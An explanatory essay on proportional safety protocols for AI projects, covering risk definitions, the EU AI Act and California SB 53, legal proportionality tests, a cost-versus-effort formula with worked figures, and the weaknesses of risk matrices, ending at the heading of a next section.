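# Proportional safety protocols for AI projects: matching safeguards to risk and recording the match

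## What a safety protocol is and why its demands vary with risk

A safety protocol for an AI project is a set of written rules that specify which protective measures the project must apply, when, and who is responsible for them. The protocol is proportional when its demands grow with the risk the project poses. Aviation and nuclear power have used proportional protocols for decades, but most of the AI protocols now in use date from 2023 or later.

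Suppose a software firm is about to release a spam filter, which moves suspected junk email to a separate folder. Suppose also that an AI developer has trained a large model that can find previously unknown security flaws in the code of a web browser or an operating system. What should each have to do before release?

The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a German regulator's guide to the European Union's AI law, places spam filters in the lowest risk class, which carries no particular obligations. The regulator only recommends that companies voluntarily follow principles such as fairness and transparency.

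The second project is real. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws in that software. Since October 2026 security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access to the company's strongest models.

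More than one model now has such abilities. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five complete attacks that the company built with an unreleased model. Some need one click from the victim, and some need none. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported a single run in which the company's cyber model confirmed 948 flaws in Linux and wrote patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,300 a flaw.

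The main reason not to hold both projects to the stricter standard is cost. A firm that had to vet every user of its spam filter would probably never release it, and the vetting would make nobody noticeably safer. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of practices published before an international summit, argues that safety matters throughout the sector but rules should not stifle innovation, so policies "must be proportionate". Safety is another reason, because few people can test a model for dangerous abilities, and time they spend on a spam filter is taken from the model that breaks into browsers.

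### The basic terms

Risk, in everyday speech, often means just the chance that something goes wrong. The legal meaning is wider. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, treats risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The Act leaves open how to combine the two. The simplest way is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × severity

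Some invented figures show why both likelihood and severity matter. Suppose the spam filter misplaces 1,000 genuine messages a day across all its customers, and each mistake does $1 of harm. That harm is almost certain and totals $365,000 a year. Suppose also that an unrestricted release of the flaw-finding model creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that costs $10 billion. The attack probably won't happen in any given year, but the expected harm is $100 million a year, about 270 times the harm from the spam filter.

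Inherent risk is the risk before anyone acts to reduce it. For the model, it includes the risk from every criminal with an account who asks for a working attack. A mitigation, or safeguard, is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Anthropic vets applicants, uses classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous uses), and gave defenders a head start on repairs. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. A vetted applicant may be dishonest, a thief may take over an honest applicant's account, or a classifier may miss a dangerous request in innocent wording. For the filter, moving suspected junk to a folder instead of deleting it is a mitigation, and the residual risk is that the user never opens the folder.

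European law divides this responsibility between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in the course of its work, so someone who filters only private mail at home is not a deployer. The distinction matters because risk depends on how software is used as well as on the software itself. If a clinic switches on the spam filter for messages from patients, the code stays the same, but a misplaced message may now delay treatment. The provider knows how often the filter makes mistakes, but only the clinic knows how those mistakes would affect its patients.

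A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The UK government defines the term by comparison with the most advanced current models, so the boundary moves as models improve. California's 2025 law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), uses a fixed threshold. According to the full text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A developer can count operations before training begins, but the count is only an indirect measure of what the model can do, and the law requires a state department to review the definition every year.

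Safety protocols for frontier models go by several names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. SB 53 uses "frontier AI framework", which it defines as documented technical and organisational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. An earlier version of the bill called them "safety and security protocols", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

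### The risk-management cycle

Handbooks divide the risk management process differently. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of many industries that found five common steps: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and control with monitoring. A finer division has eight steps: identify, assess, grade, mitigate, reassess, decide, record and monitor.

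To identify risks, a team lists what could go wrong in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Published lists help identify known AI risks. To find others, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which people attack the system without a set list of things to look for. As an example of what a fixed list can miss, they describe a team that checks whether a model learned dangerous biology in training but overlooks that users can now paste in long documents, from which the model can pick up the same knowledge during use.

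Assessing risk means estimating the probability and severity of harm. For a spam filter, a sample of sorted mail is enough. No such record exists for the flaw-finding model, so the team has to trace the path to harm step by step: a criminal group finds a flaw with the model's help, turns it into an attack, gets the attack into a company, and does damage. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to master to raise a group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Those tasks then become a test that ties a model's score to a real-world risk.

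The team then gives the risk a level, which for the filter is "minimal". Companies use their own levels for the most capable models. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that OpenAI put its Astra model at "Critical", the level for models that can independently find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems.

The grade determines the mitigations. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI restricted Astra's full cyber abilities to a limited group of testers. Ideally a company settles such measures before it knows the test results, because afterwards it has a finished product and a reason to be lenient with itself. Campos and colleagues therefore propose thresholds in if-then pairs. If a model reaches a given score on a dangerous task, its safeguards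 must also reach a given score, such as the share of attacks they stop. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people for credit, the AI Act ranks safety measures by preference. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider first removes risks through design as far as technically feasible, then adds controls for the risks it cannot remove, and then informs the deployer and, where necessary, trains them.

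A team can easily skip reassessment if it assumes that installing every safeguard on its list has made the risk low, but the list was a guess made before the model existed. The UK government catalogue warns that safeguards agreed in advance may not be enough, and asks teams to reassess the residual risk once they are in place. Someone then has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, preferably using a rule fixed beforehand, called an acceptance criterion. If the risk is not acceptable, the team adds safeguards or stops.

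The last two steps, recording and monitoring, make it possible to correct the decision later. The record, often a table called a risk register, lists each risk with its level, its safeguards and the person responsible. Monitoring compares the risk estimates with what happens. If a model gains access to new tools or a customer fine-tunes it, its risks may need to be reassessed and the steps that follow repeated.

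The whole cycle might take an afternoon and fill a page for the spam filter, but for a frontier model it takes many people and continues for as long as the model is in use. Proportionality thus applies to the assessment as well as to the safeguards. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models adopts the principle that the degree of scrutiny and the detail of the documentation should match the risk. This is somewhat circular, because a team must know roughly how large a risk is before it can decide how carefully to measure it. In practice, teams use a quick first pass to sort the obvious cases, but a project wrongly sorted as harmless may never get a closer assessment.

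### Two short texts

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) calls for effort to match risk. The 21st of its 23 principles is that risks from AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones, need planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had gathered researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers at Asilomar in California. According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), it surveyed them before the meeting, revised its draft, had small groups rework it, and kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

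The principle drew such broad support partly because it didn't require anyone to do anything specific. In August 2018 the California Legislature passed a resolution endorsing all 23 principles. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) celebrated the endorsement but acknowledged that the principles establish no enforceable policies.

The same legislature returned to the idea in SB 53. In the law's sixteenth and last finding, legislators declare that they intend to create more transparency, but that collective safety will also depend in part on frontier developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

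The California sentence closely resembles the Asilomar one, although the law doesn't cite it. Asilomar's "expected impact" suggests probability times severity, while California's "scale" suggests mainly severity and leaves the role of probability unclear. "Foreseeable" limits the risks covered to those a developer could have anticipated, which is fairer to the developer but less useful against surprises. California also specifies who must take care, which the Asilomar text does not.

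The finding has little legal force on its own. It explains the law's purpose, and the duties that follow are mainly to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law more favorably, as turning abstract debate into a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. That seems partly right, because a court can compare a developer's conduct with the framework the developer published. But the law gives the court no standard for judging whether the framework was strict enough for the risk.

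### Who writes protocols and who checks them

Companies write the protocols that apply most directly to frontier models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, thirteen more developers promised to publish frameworks like those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Standards bodies publish general methods that any organisation can adopt, such as the international standards ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 and the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards institute. Legislatures decide which of these practices become compulsory, and for whom.

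Campos and colleagues find that AI companies' frameworks generally ignore the literature on risk management, and that none of the developers had explicitly stated how much risk it was prepared to accept. In aviation a regulator sets that level, whereas an AI developer sets it implicitly through the safeguards it chooses.

Checking begins inside the company. Campos and colleagues want a named owner for each risk, oversight by the board, and auditors independent enough to challenge a decision. For checks from outside, the AI Act provides for national market surveillance authorities and for notified bodies, independent organisations that test and certify certain systems. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments. An earlier version of the California bill also required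 independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to meet opponents' concerns.

### Three questions

Within weeks of its publication, the Asilomar principle faced questions about what safety efforts should be proportional to. Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, asked six researchers and philosophers about the principle. The philosopher Patrick Lin asked whether "commensurate" referred to the probability, the damage or the two multiplied. He imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone but had only a 0.000001% chance of happening. If it killed all eight billion people, the expected death toll would be 80, the same as for an accident certain to kill 80 people, yet few people would prepare for the two in the same way. Nate Soares, who then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the whole scheme.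 He argued that attention should depend on how much good it can do, so a smaller risk that people can reduce may deserve more of it than a larger one they cannot. The computer scientist Dan Weld warned against judging a system's risk by its intelligence. Knight Capital's fairly simple trading program lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while the far more intelligent AlphaGo could hurt no one because it only plays a board game.

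A rule that safety effort must rise with risk doesn't specify how much effort is enough. A developer who spends an hour on the safety of a spam filter and a day on that of a frontier model would satisfy this rule. Article 9 of the AI Act requires that the residual risk of a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't set a numerical threshold or specify who makes the judgment.

Anyone who doubts a spam filter can check the junk folder, but the public depended heavily on Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let the company prove later what it had found without revealing it now. This secrecy protected everyone who used the affected software, but it also kept outsiders from working out whether about fifty organisations were too many to trust with the model or too few to repair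 the flaws in time.

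## What "proportional" means

People who call for a "proportional" safety protocol can mean three things. An engineer usually means graded effort, in which a project that could do more harm gets more testing and stronger safeguards. A European lawyer means a legal test that limits what the state may demand of companies and citizens. A regulator with too few inspectors means risk-based targeting, which sends inspectors to the largest risks.

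The EU's AI Act mixes all of these. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann) describes rules that get stricter as the risk class rises, a treaty requirement that the Act go no further than its aims need, and a large exempt class that keeps regulators from using their resources on trivial systems. *Between risk management and proportionality* (Mahler, 2022) examined the Commission's draft, which already used risk levels as thresholds for its rules.

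### Graded effort, the legal test and risk-based targeting

Graded effort applies to whoever builds or runs the system. The Act's rule on human oversight, for example, requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". On Teichmann's reading, a system that sorts emergency patients may need staff who can step in at once, while one that screens CVs may need only periodic audits and a way to override it.

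The legal test of proportionality restrains public authorities. It became important in the review of EU rules and administrative decisions from 1970 onwards, according to the Max-EuP encyclopedia entry *Principle of Proportionality*. Under the Court of Justice's judgment in *Fedesa and Others* (1990), a ban on an economic activity is lawful only if it is appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. If several measures would work, lawmakers must choose the least onerous, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim.

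In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this test to how much evaluation a regulator may require of a frontier model. In their terms, a required evaluation must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

An evaluation is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk in question. It should resemble real conditions, address a specific path to harm, follow sound measurement practice and be able to detect changes in ability. A test on which every model already scores near the maximum cannot detect such changes. An evaluation is necessary if no alternative is at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes computing costs, staff time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. An evaluation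 is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the value of what it reveals.

Mougan and colleagues use the example of a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of the three tests they compare, shows the model the code segments where the test's designers planted flaws. A model that fails even then is unlikely to manage a real attack, but a pass is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to the conditions security experts work in and covers more stages of an attack, but testers have to set up and coordinate several systems. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most. All three are necessary in the legal sense, because each can provide some level of information that neither of the others provides for less, so the choice among them depends on balance. Mougan and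 colleagues suggest that a regulator might require HonestCyberEval by default and the others only when there are signs of higher risk.

Starting with a low-effort test also partly solves the circularity in proportional assessment, but it works best for weak models. A model as strong as Claude Mythos Preview would presumably pass HonestCyberEval, so this first step provides little information about the frontier models of 2026.

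Regulators target by risk because they are short of staff. Black and Baldwin (2010) observe in *Really responsive risk-based regulation* that regulators have more rules than they can enforce in every firm at all times, so they have always had to choose. A risk-based regulator chooses openly, by scoring firms and directing inspections to those with high scores. The Hampton Review of 2005 recommended this approach to every British regulator, and a statutory duty followed.

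Black and Baldwin use two invented companies to show how this can go wrong. Scatterco poses 90 units of risk. It has many sites and disorganised managers, so £5,000 of enforcement lowers its risk only to 70. Millco poses 80 units, but it has one site and cooperative managers, so the same £5,000 lowers its risk to 20. A regulator who targets the company with the highest risk score removes 20 units of risk, when spending the same money on Millco would have removed 60.

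Black and Baldwin advise against repairing this by putting a firm's cooperativeness into its risk score. If resistance raises the score, the regulator gives priority to the firms that are hardest and most expensive to change. If resistance lowers it, firms have a reason to resist. They would assess risk and cooperativeness separately and let the regulator decide openly how to trade them off.

A measure can satisfy one idea of proportionality and fail another. Requiring expensive tests only for the most capable models matches the burden to the risk, but it fails the legal test if an equally informative evaluation costs half as much. A rule that every AI provider must publish an address for complaints would probably pass the legal test, since it costs almost nothing, but it applies equally to a spam filter and a frontier model. A regulator who sends every inspector to Scatterco targets the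 largest risk but wastes most of the effort.

The legal test also limits only what authorities may demand. It doesn't require a company to do anything, and it doesn't apply to precautions a company chooses to take. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, it did not have to show that no lighter restriction would have worked.

### How fast should effort grow?

A simple formula shows how much effort a given risk deserves. Let H be the expected harm if nobody does anything about it, and suppose each unit of safety effort removes the same fraction of whatever harm remains. After m units, the residual harm is

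H·exp(−k·m)

where k measures how effective each unit is. If k is 0.5, one unit removes about 39% of the remaining harm. If each unit costs c, then harm and effort together cost

H·exp(−k·m) + c·m

and the best m is the one that makes this total smallest. A little more effort reduces harm at the rate k·H·exp(−k·m) and costs c, so it is worth adding until the two are equal. Solving for m gives

m = (1/k)·ln(kH/c)

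as long as kH is greater than c. Otherwise even the first bit of effort costs more than it saves, and the best amount is zero.

The table uses invented figures, with k at 0.5 and c at €1 million.

| Expected harm with no effort | Best effort | Cost of effort | Residual harm | Harm plus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 0 units | €0 | €1 million | €1 million |
| €20 million | 4.6 units | €4.6 million | €2 million | €6.6 million |
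| €200 million | 9.2 units | €9.2 million | €2 million | €11.2 million |
| €2 billion | 13.8 units | €13.8 million | €2 million | €15.8 million |

The best level of effort rises with risk, but much more slowly. When expected harm grows tenfold, from €20 million to €200 million, the best effort only doubles, and the next tenfold increase adds another 4.6 units. A firm that took "proportional" literally would respond to the first increase by multiplying its spending by ten, to €46 million. That would reduce expected harm to about two cents, but nearly all of the extra money would be wasted.

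Residual harm is the same in the last three rows because it equals c/k, which doesn't depend on H. The firm stops adding units when the next one isn't worth its price, and by then the larger risk has fallen to the same level as the smaller one. Safety regulators who ask for risk "as low as reasonably practicable" require firms to go beyond this break-even point, because they excuse a firm from a further measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

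The formula also accounts for Millco and Scatterco. If their risks fall as it assumes, £5,000 is about five and a half times as effective at Millco, which easily outweighs Scatterco's slightly larger starting risk.

### The argument for graded effort

The usual argument for proportionality has three premises: safety effort is scarce, more effort on the same project brings diminishing returns, and people can rank risks before any harm occurs. If all three hold, moving an hour of testing from a well-tested spam filter to a barely tested frontier model reduces total harm. A protocol should keep moving hours this way until another move would no longer reduce it.

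Scarcity is clearly real for regulators and for the few people who can test a model for dangerous abilities, but a rich developer's appeal to it is less convincing. Mougan and colleagues would weigh burden against a provider's size and capacity, and ask how far the provider created its own constraints. By that standard, a company that chooses to announce a release date two weeks away has a poor case for skipping a three-week test.

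Safety work can also get cheaper, as OpenAI's automated patching of Linux suggests. If the price of a unit of effort in the formula falls from €1 million to €100,000, the best effort rises by 4.6 units for both the €20 million and the €200 million project, and residual harm falls to €200,000. A protocol that was proportional last year may therefore be too lax now, even if the risk hasn't changed. Teichmann similarly argues that because the Act refers to the "state of the art", providers must do more as better methods become available.

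Much testing has diminishing returns, because testers find the obvious faults in the first few days. Security measures, however, often achieve little until all of them are in place. A developer that vets every customer but leaves the model's files on a poorly protected server has little protection against a capable thief. Suppose a set of protections costs €10 million, removes 99% of the harm when complete, and does nothing when half finished. It isn't worth buying for a project with an expected harm of €5 million, but it is at €20 million, and at €200 million the developer should buy exactly the same set. The right amount to spend then jumps at a threshold and stays flat, which is one reason to write protocols in tiers.

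The ranking premise is the weakest. Black and Baldwin point out that regulators have good data on common incidents but often cannot calculate a reliable probability for rare ones, and that a numerical score can hide how unsure the assessor was. Public concern is not a reliable substitute for this data. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes how people judge a hazard by how easily examples come to mind, so they worry a great deal about air travel and hardly at all about heat waves. Unfamiliar risks also alarm people more than familiar ones that are statistically larger, which could easily distort a ranking of AI projects.

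Ranking projects one at a time can also miss risks that they share. After the financial crisis of 2007–9, many people concluded that risk-based regulation had failed to protect the British public from the collapse of the banks. Black and Baldwin draw the lesson that regulators must look at risks across the whole system as well as inside each firm. Similarly, if thousands of employers use the same hiring software to screen applicants, each use may look minor, but a single fault could shut the same people out of jobs at all of them.

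Even so, a rough ranking is enough for many decisions. It is clear without a precise probability that a model that breaks into operating systems deserves more attention than a spam filter. Under the formula, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two changes the best effort by only about 1.4 units. The exception is a project that someone wrongly puts below the point where effort starts, since it gets no effort.

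Soares objects to the Asilomar principle because he thinks effort should go where it can do the most good. Better ranking would not answer that objection, which the Millco and Scatterco cases illustrate with numbers. Matching effort to risk is a good rule where safeguards work about equally well across projects.

### Four difficult cases

Two projects can have the same expected harm even though only one of them could do something irreversible. One firm's billing system might be certain to cause €20 million of errors a year, while another firm's system has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a €200 billion disaster. H is €20 million for both, so both get 4.6 units of effort. But the billing errors show up in the accounts within months, and the first firm can refund its customers and correct its estimate. The second firm gets no such feedback. If the true chance of disaster were 0.1% a year,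 ten times the estimate, there would still be a 90% chance of a century without one, compared with 99% if the estimate were right. The firm would almost certainly not discover its mistake from experience in time, although the project needed 9.2 units all along. So even someone who is happy to multiply probability by severity has a reason to be extra cautious about irreversible harm. People who think that the death of everyone is worse than the sum of the individual deaths have a further reason.

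A safeguard can be worth adopting against a small risk if it is cheap enough. Suppose expected harm is only €100,000, but a unit of effort costs €1,000 and is as effective as before. The best level of effort is then 7.8 units, which costs under €8,000 and is more effort than the €20 million project gets in the table. A protocol that sorts projects by risk alone would require nothing here. Moving suspected spam to a folder instead of deleting it is a similarly cheap measure, and a sensible firm would adopt it without waiting for a risk assessment. Teichmann's account of "appropriate" measures under the Act also weighs cost. A provider should make a slight software change that prevents a serious failure, but may not have to spend an enormous sum to remove a marginal risk. Cheap fixes still take up attention, however, and a team with hundreds of them to make may neglect an expensive measure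 that matters more.

The formula is misleading for a large risk that known measures barely reduce. If H is €200 million but k is only 0.004, then kH is €0.8 million, less than the price of a unit, and the best effort is zero. A firm that followed this result would spend nothing on safety and release the product. This is a mistake because the formula assumes the project will go ahead, and the firm can also decide to stop it. The project should proceed only if its benefits to society, not just the firm's revenue, exceed the residual harm plus the cost of the safeguards. In this example, the benefits would have to exceed €200 million.

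The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets a stricter rule that doesn't depend on benefits. Developers who sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks, the large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The lack of a good safeguard is therefore a reason to hold the model back and to fund research into safeguards. The formula ignores such research because it treats k as given.

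Harm to rights is difficult for another reason. Suppose a hiring system rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group, and correcting it would cost the employer more than the applicants lose in wages. Under the formula, the employer should not correct it. Teichmann expects the opposite under the AI Act, because residual bias that produces systematic discrimination conflicts with a right and so would probably count as unacceptable. The employer may compensate the applicants through a settlement afterwards, but it cannot pay in advance for permission to discriminate.

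European data protection authorities made a similar distinction in 2014. According to the law firm Hunton, their joint working party held that a risk-based approach should make compliance "scalable and proportionate" and should not serve as an "alternative to well-established data protection rights". By the same reasoning, neither a bakery that hires one assistant nor an employer that screens a million applicants may discriminate, but the larger employer should search for bias much harder.

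Proportionality in its legal sense still applies to decisions about rights. The AI Act bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a missing person. Teichmann notes that necessity and proportionality tests apply even to these exceptions. Here the legal test protects passers-by from the police, rather than companies from the regulator as in Mougan and colleagues' example.

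### The precautionary objection

Graded effort depends on an estimate of H, and a new technology may not have a good one. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting before the evidence is complete. Its supporters can object that a proportional protocol will treat an unmeasured risk as a small one, so that safeguards are added only after harm has occurred and provided data on the risk. The versions Sunstein collects vary widely in strength. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty about threats of "serious or irreversible damage" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The Wingspread Declaration, from a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials and activists, calls for precaution even when cause and effect are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

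Sunstein replies that the strong version "leads in no direction at all". Regulating and doing nothing both carry risks, so a rule against every step that might cause harm forbids every option. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses from a new technology more strongly than the benefits they would miss without it, they assume that nature is benign, and they pay too little attention to probability and to the side effects of regulation.

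Mythos Preview is an example of a model that was risky both to release and to withhold. A strict precautionary rule would have kept it from everyone, because nobody could prove that access was harmless. But withholding it from defenders too would have left the OpenBSD flaw in place for the next attacker to find, so a strict rule would also have forbidden withholding it.

This reply defeats the strong principle, but it is less effective against the worry behind it. Sunstein accepts that a low risk can justify regulation and that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of disaster. He also cites cases, including asbestos, in which governments reacted too slowly to real dangers. The risks on the two sides can also differ in size. If delaying a release would mean losing a few months of benefits, while releasing it by mistake could cause permanent damage, the person deciding has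 a reason to delay.

The formula gives some support to precaution. Suppose a team cannot tell whether H is €20 million or €200 million. If it assumes €20 million and is wrong, it buys 4.6 units of effort, and harm and effort together cost €24.6 million, which is €13.4 million more than necessary. If it assumes €200 million and is wrong, it buys 9.2 units and wastes only €2.8 million. Underestimating the risk is almost five times as costly as overestimating it. A team that considers the two figures equally likely should buy about 8 units, much closer to the amount for the higher risk. Uncertainty about a risk is therefore a reason to buy more effort than the midpoint between the low and high amounts, at least where the effort works and the extra cost is modest.

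European practice combines the two principles in this way. Mougan and colleagues would give considerable weight to continuing evaluations until confidence in the estimate is adequate, even though each round adds to the burden. The Code of Practice endorses both principles. It asks developers to consider where trends in their models are heading when they identify risks, and to add a safety margin in case the assessment is wrong or the safeguards fail. It also adopts the more useful half of the Wingspread idea by requiring the developer, who knows most about the model, to justify going ahead. The developer has to show that the risk is acceptable but doesn't have to prove that there is none.

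## How a risk is given a level

A protocol that matches safeguards to risk must first grade the risk. Expected harm is the most direct measure, but it is often the hardest to estimate. Regulators and developers can instead grade a project by its intended use, by what the model can do, or by how much computation went into training it. The same project can get a high grade on one of these scales and a low grade on another, so the choice of scale partly determines which safeguards it gets.

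### Grading by use

The EU's AI Act grades AI systems by purpose and bans uses at the highest level of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned uses, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Lawmakers added the ninth in 2026. It covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect in December.

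High-risk uses come next, such as sorting CVs, grading exams and scoring people for credit. A third class carries only transparency duties. The provider of a chatbot, for example, must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine. Everything else, such as spam filters, poses minimal or no risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law, lists this class as not regulated.

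Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. First, it is high-risk if it is a product that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, or a safety component of such a product. Second, it can be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which covers areas such as employment and education. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but listed systems that profile people are always high-risk. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for listed uses to December 2027 and those for products to August 2028.

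The provider grades its own system, and national market surveillance authorities supervise the result. The grade depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the Commission's draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by forbidding hiring uses in its terms of service if its examples or sales pitch promote them. A system presented as useful for almost anything also counts as high-risk, unless the provider excludes high-risk uses in all of its materials.

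Customers can also change a system's risk level. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants may take on the duties of a provider. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, so a provider presumably cannot avoid the rules by dividing the work among several programs.

These guidelines are still a draft. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, ahead of formal adoption, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists no final version among the latest developments on 24 November. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

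The big practical advantage of grading by use is that nobody has to estimate a probability. A small software firm can look up recruitment in a list, but it probably couldn't calculate the chance that its CV sorter will wrong somebody. The list also protects rights that are hard to value in money.

The disadvantage is that the class reflects lawmakers' judgement about a whole category. A CV sorter falls into the same class whether a bakery uses it once a year or it screens a million applicants, and whether it is accurate or badly biased. The list also omits new uses until somebody adds them, although the Commission reviews it every year and can amend it.

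A frontier model fits this scheme badly because it has no single use. Under the draft, an AI assistant marketed for any kind of office work could be high-risk because that work includes ranking job applicants. An ability to break into operating systems would not affect its grade, because finding software flaws isn't a listed use. The Act therefore has separate rules that, in the European Parliament's words, regulate general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

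### Grading by probability and severity

Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. Measure 3.4 lets them express the estimate in words or numbers, in any adequate format, such as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this commitment a major advance, because companies typically compare a model's test results with capability thresholds instead of estimating the risk itself.

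A score is a single number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical". Canada's government uses a questionnaire to give its automated decisions an impact score. Scores are easy to read and to attach rules to. But a reader can't tell from "moderate" whether the harm is frequent and mild or rare and severe, and two companies may use the same word for risks of very different sizes.

A risk matrix shows probability and severity separately, on the two axes of a grid, and the team places each risk in a cell. The Code's examples include a cell described in words ("probability: unlikely" and "impact: high") and a cell defined by a percentage range and a range of damage in euros.

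Even a matrix with numbers is very coarse. Suppose one cell covers probabilities from 1% to 10% and losses from €1 million to €10 million. The smallest risk in the cell, a 1% chance of losing €1 million, has an expected loss of €10,000. The largest, a 10% chance of losing €10 million, has an expected loss of €1 million. A team that looks only at the cell would treat both risks alike, although the expected loss of the second is a hundred times that of the first. In general, a cell that spans a factor of a in probability and a factor of b in severity spans a factor of a × b in expected loss.

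Smaller cells narrow the range of expected losses within each cell, but the grid soon becomes unwieldy. To keep that range within a factor of two, each cell could span only a factor of √2, or about 1.4, in probability and the same in severity. Probabilities from 0.01% to 100% would then need 27 rows.

A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. A 9% chance of losing €9 million falls in the cell described above and has an expected loss of €810,000. An 11% chance of losing €1.1 million has an expected loss of only €121,000, but it gets a higher grade because it falls in the next probability row up.

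The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a risk matrix can be worse than useless when severe harms are less likely than mild ones, as they often are. A simple matrix might divide probability at 50% and losses at €50 million. A risk below both lines is low, a risk above one of them is medium, and a risk above both is high.

| Probability | Loss | Grade | Expected loss |
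|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | €38 million | Low | €14.1 million |
| 60% | €15 million | Medium | €9 million |
| 10% | €65 million | Medium | €6.5 million |

A team that dealt with the medium risks first would leave the largest one until last. Flipping a coin would do better here.

Matrices do have one advantage over multiplying probability by severity. Whoever draws the grid can put the boundaries anywhere, so a matrix can build in extra caution about severe harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not, while for relatively insignificant harm, 85% is acceptable and 95% is not.

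A probability distribution gives the chance of every possible size of loss, so it contains the most information. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of causing no loss next year, a 9% chance of causing a €1 million loss and a 1% chance of causing a €100 million loss. The expected loss is €1.09 million, and about 92% of it comes from the 1% case. A team that sees only the €1.09 million figure might spend its time on the more common €1 million failures, whereas seeing the whole distribution would probably lead it to work on preventing the €100 million loss. However, somebody has to estimate the 1% chance, which is difficult.

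### Adding risks together

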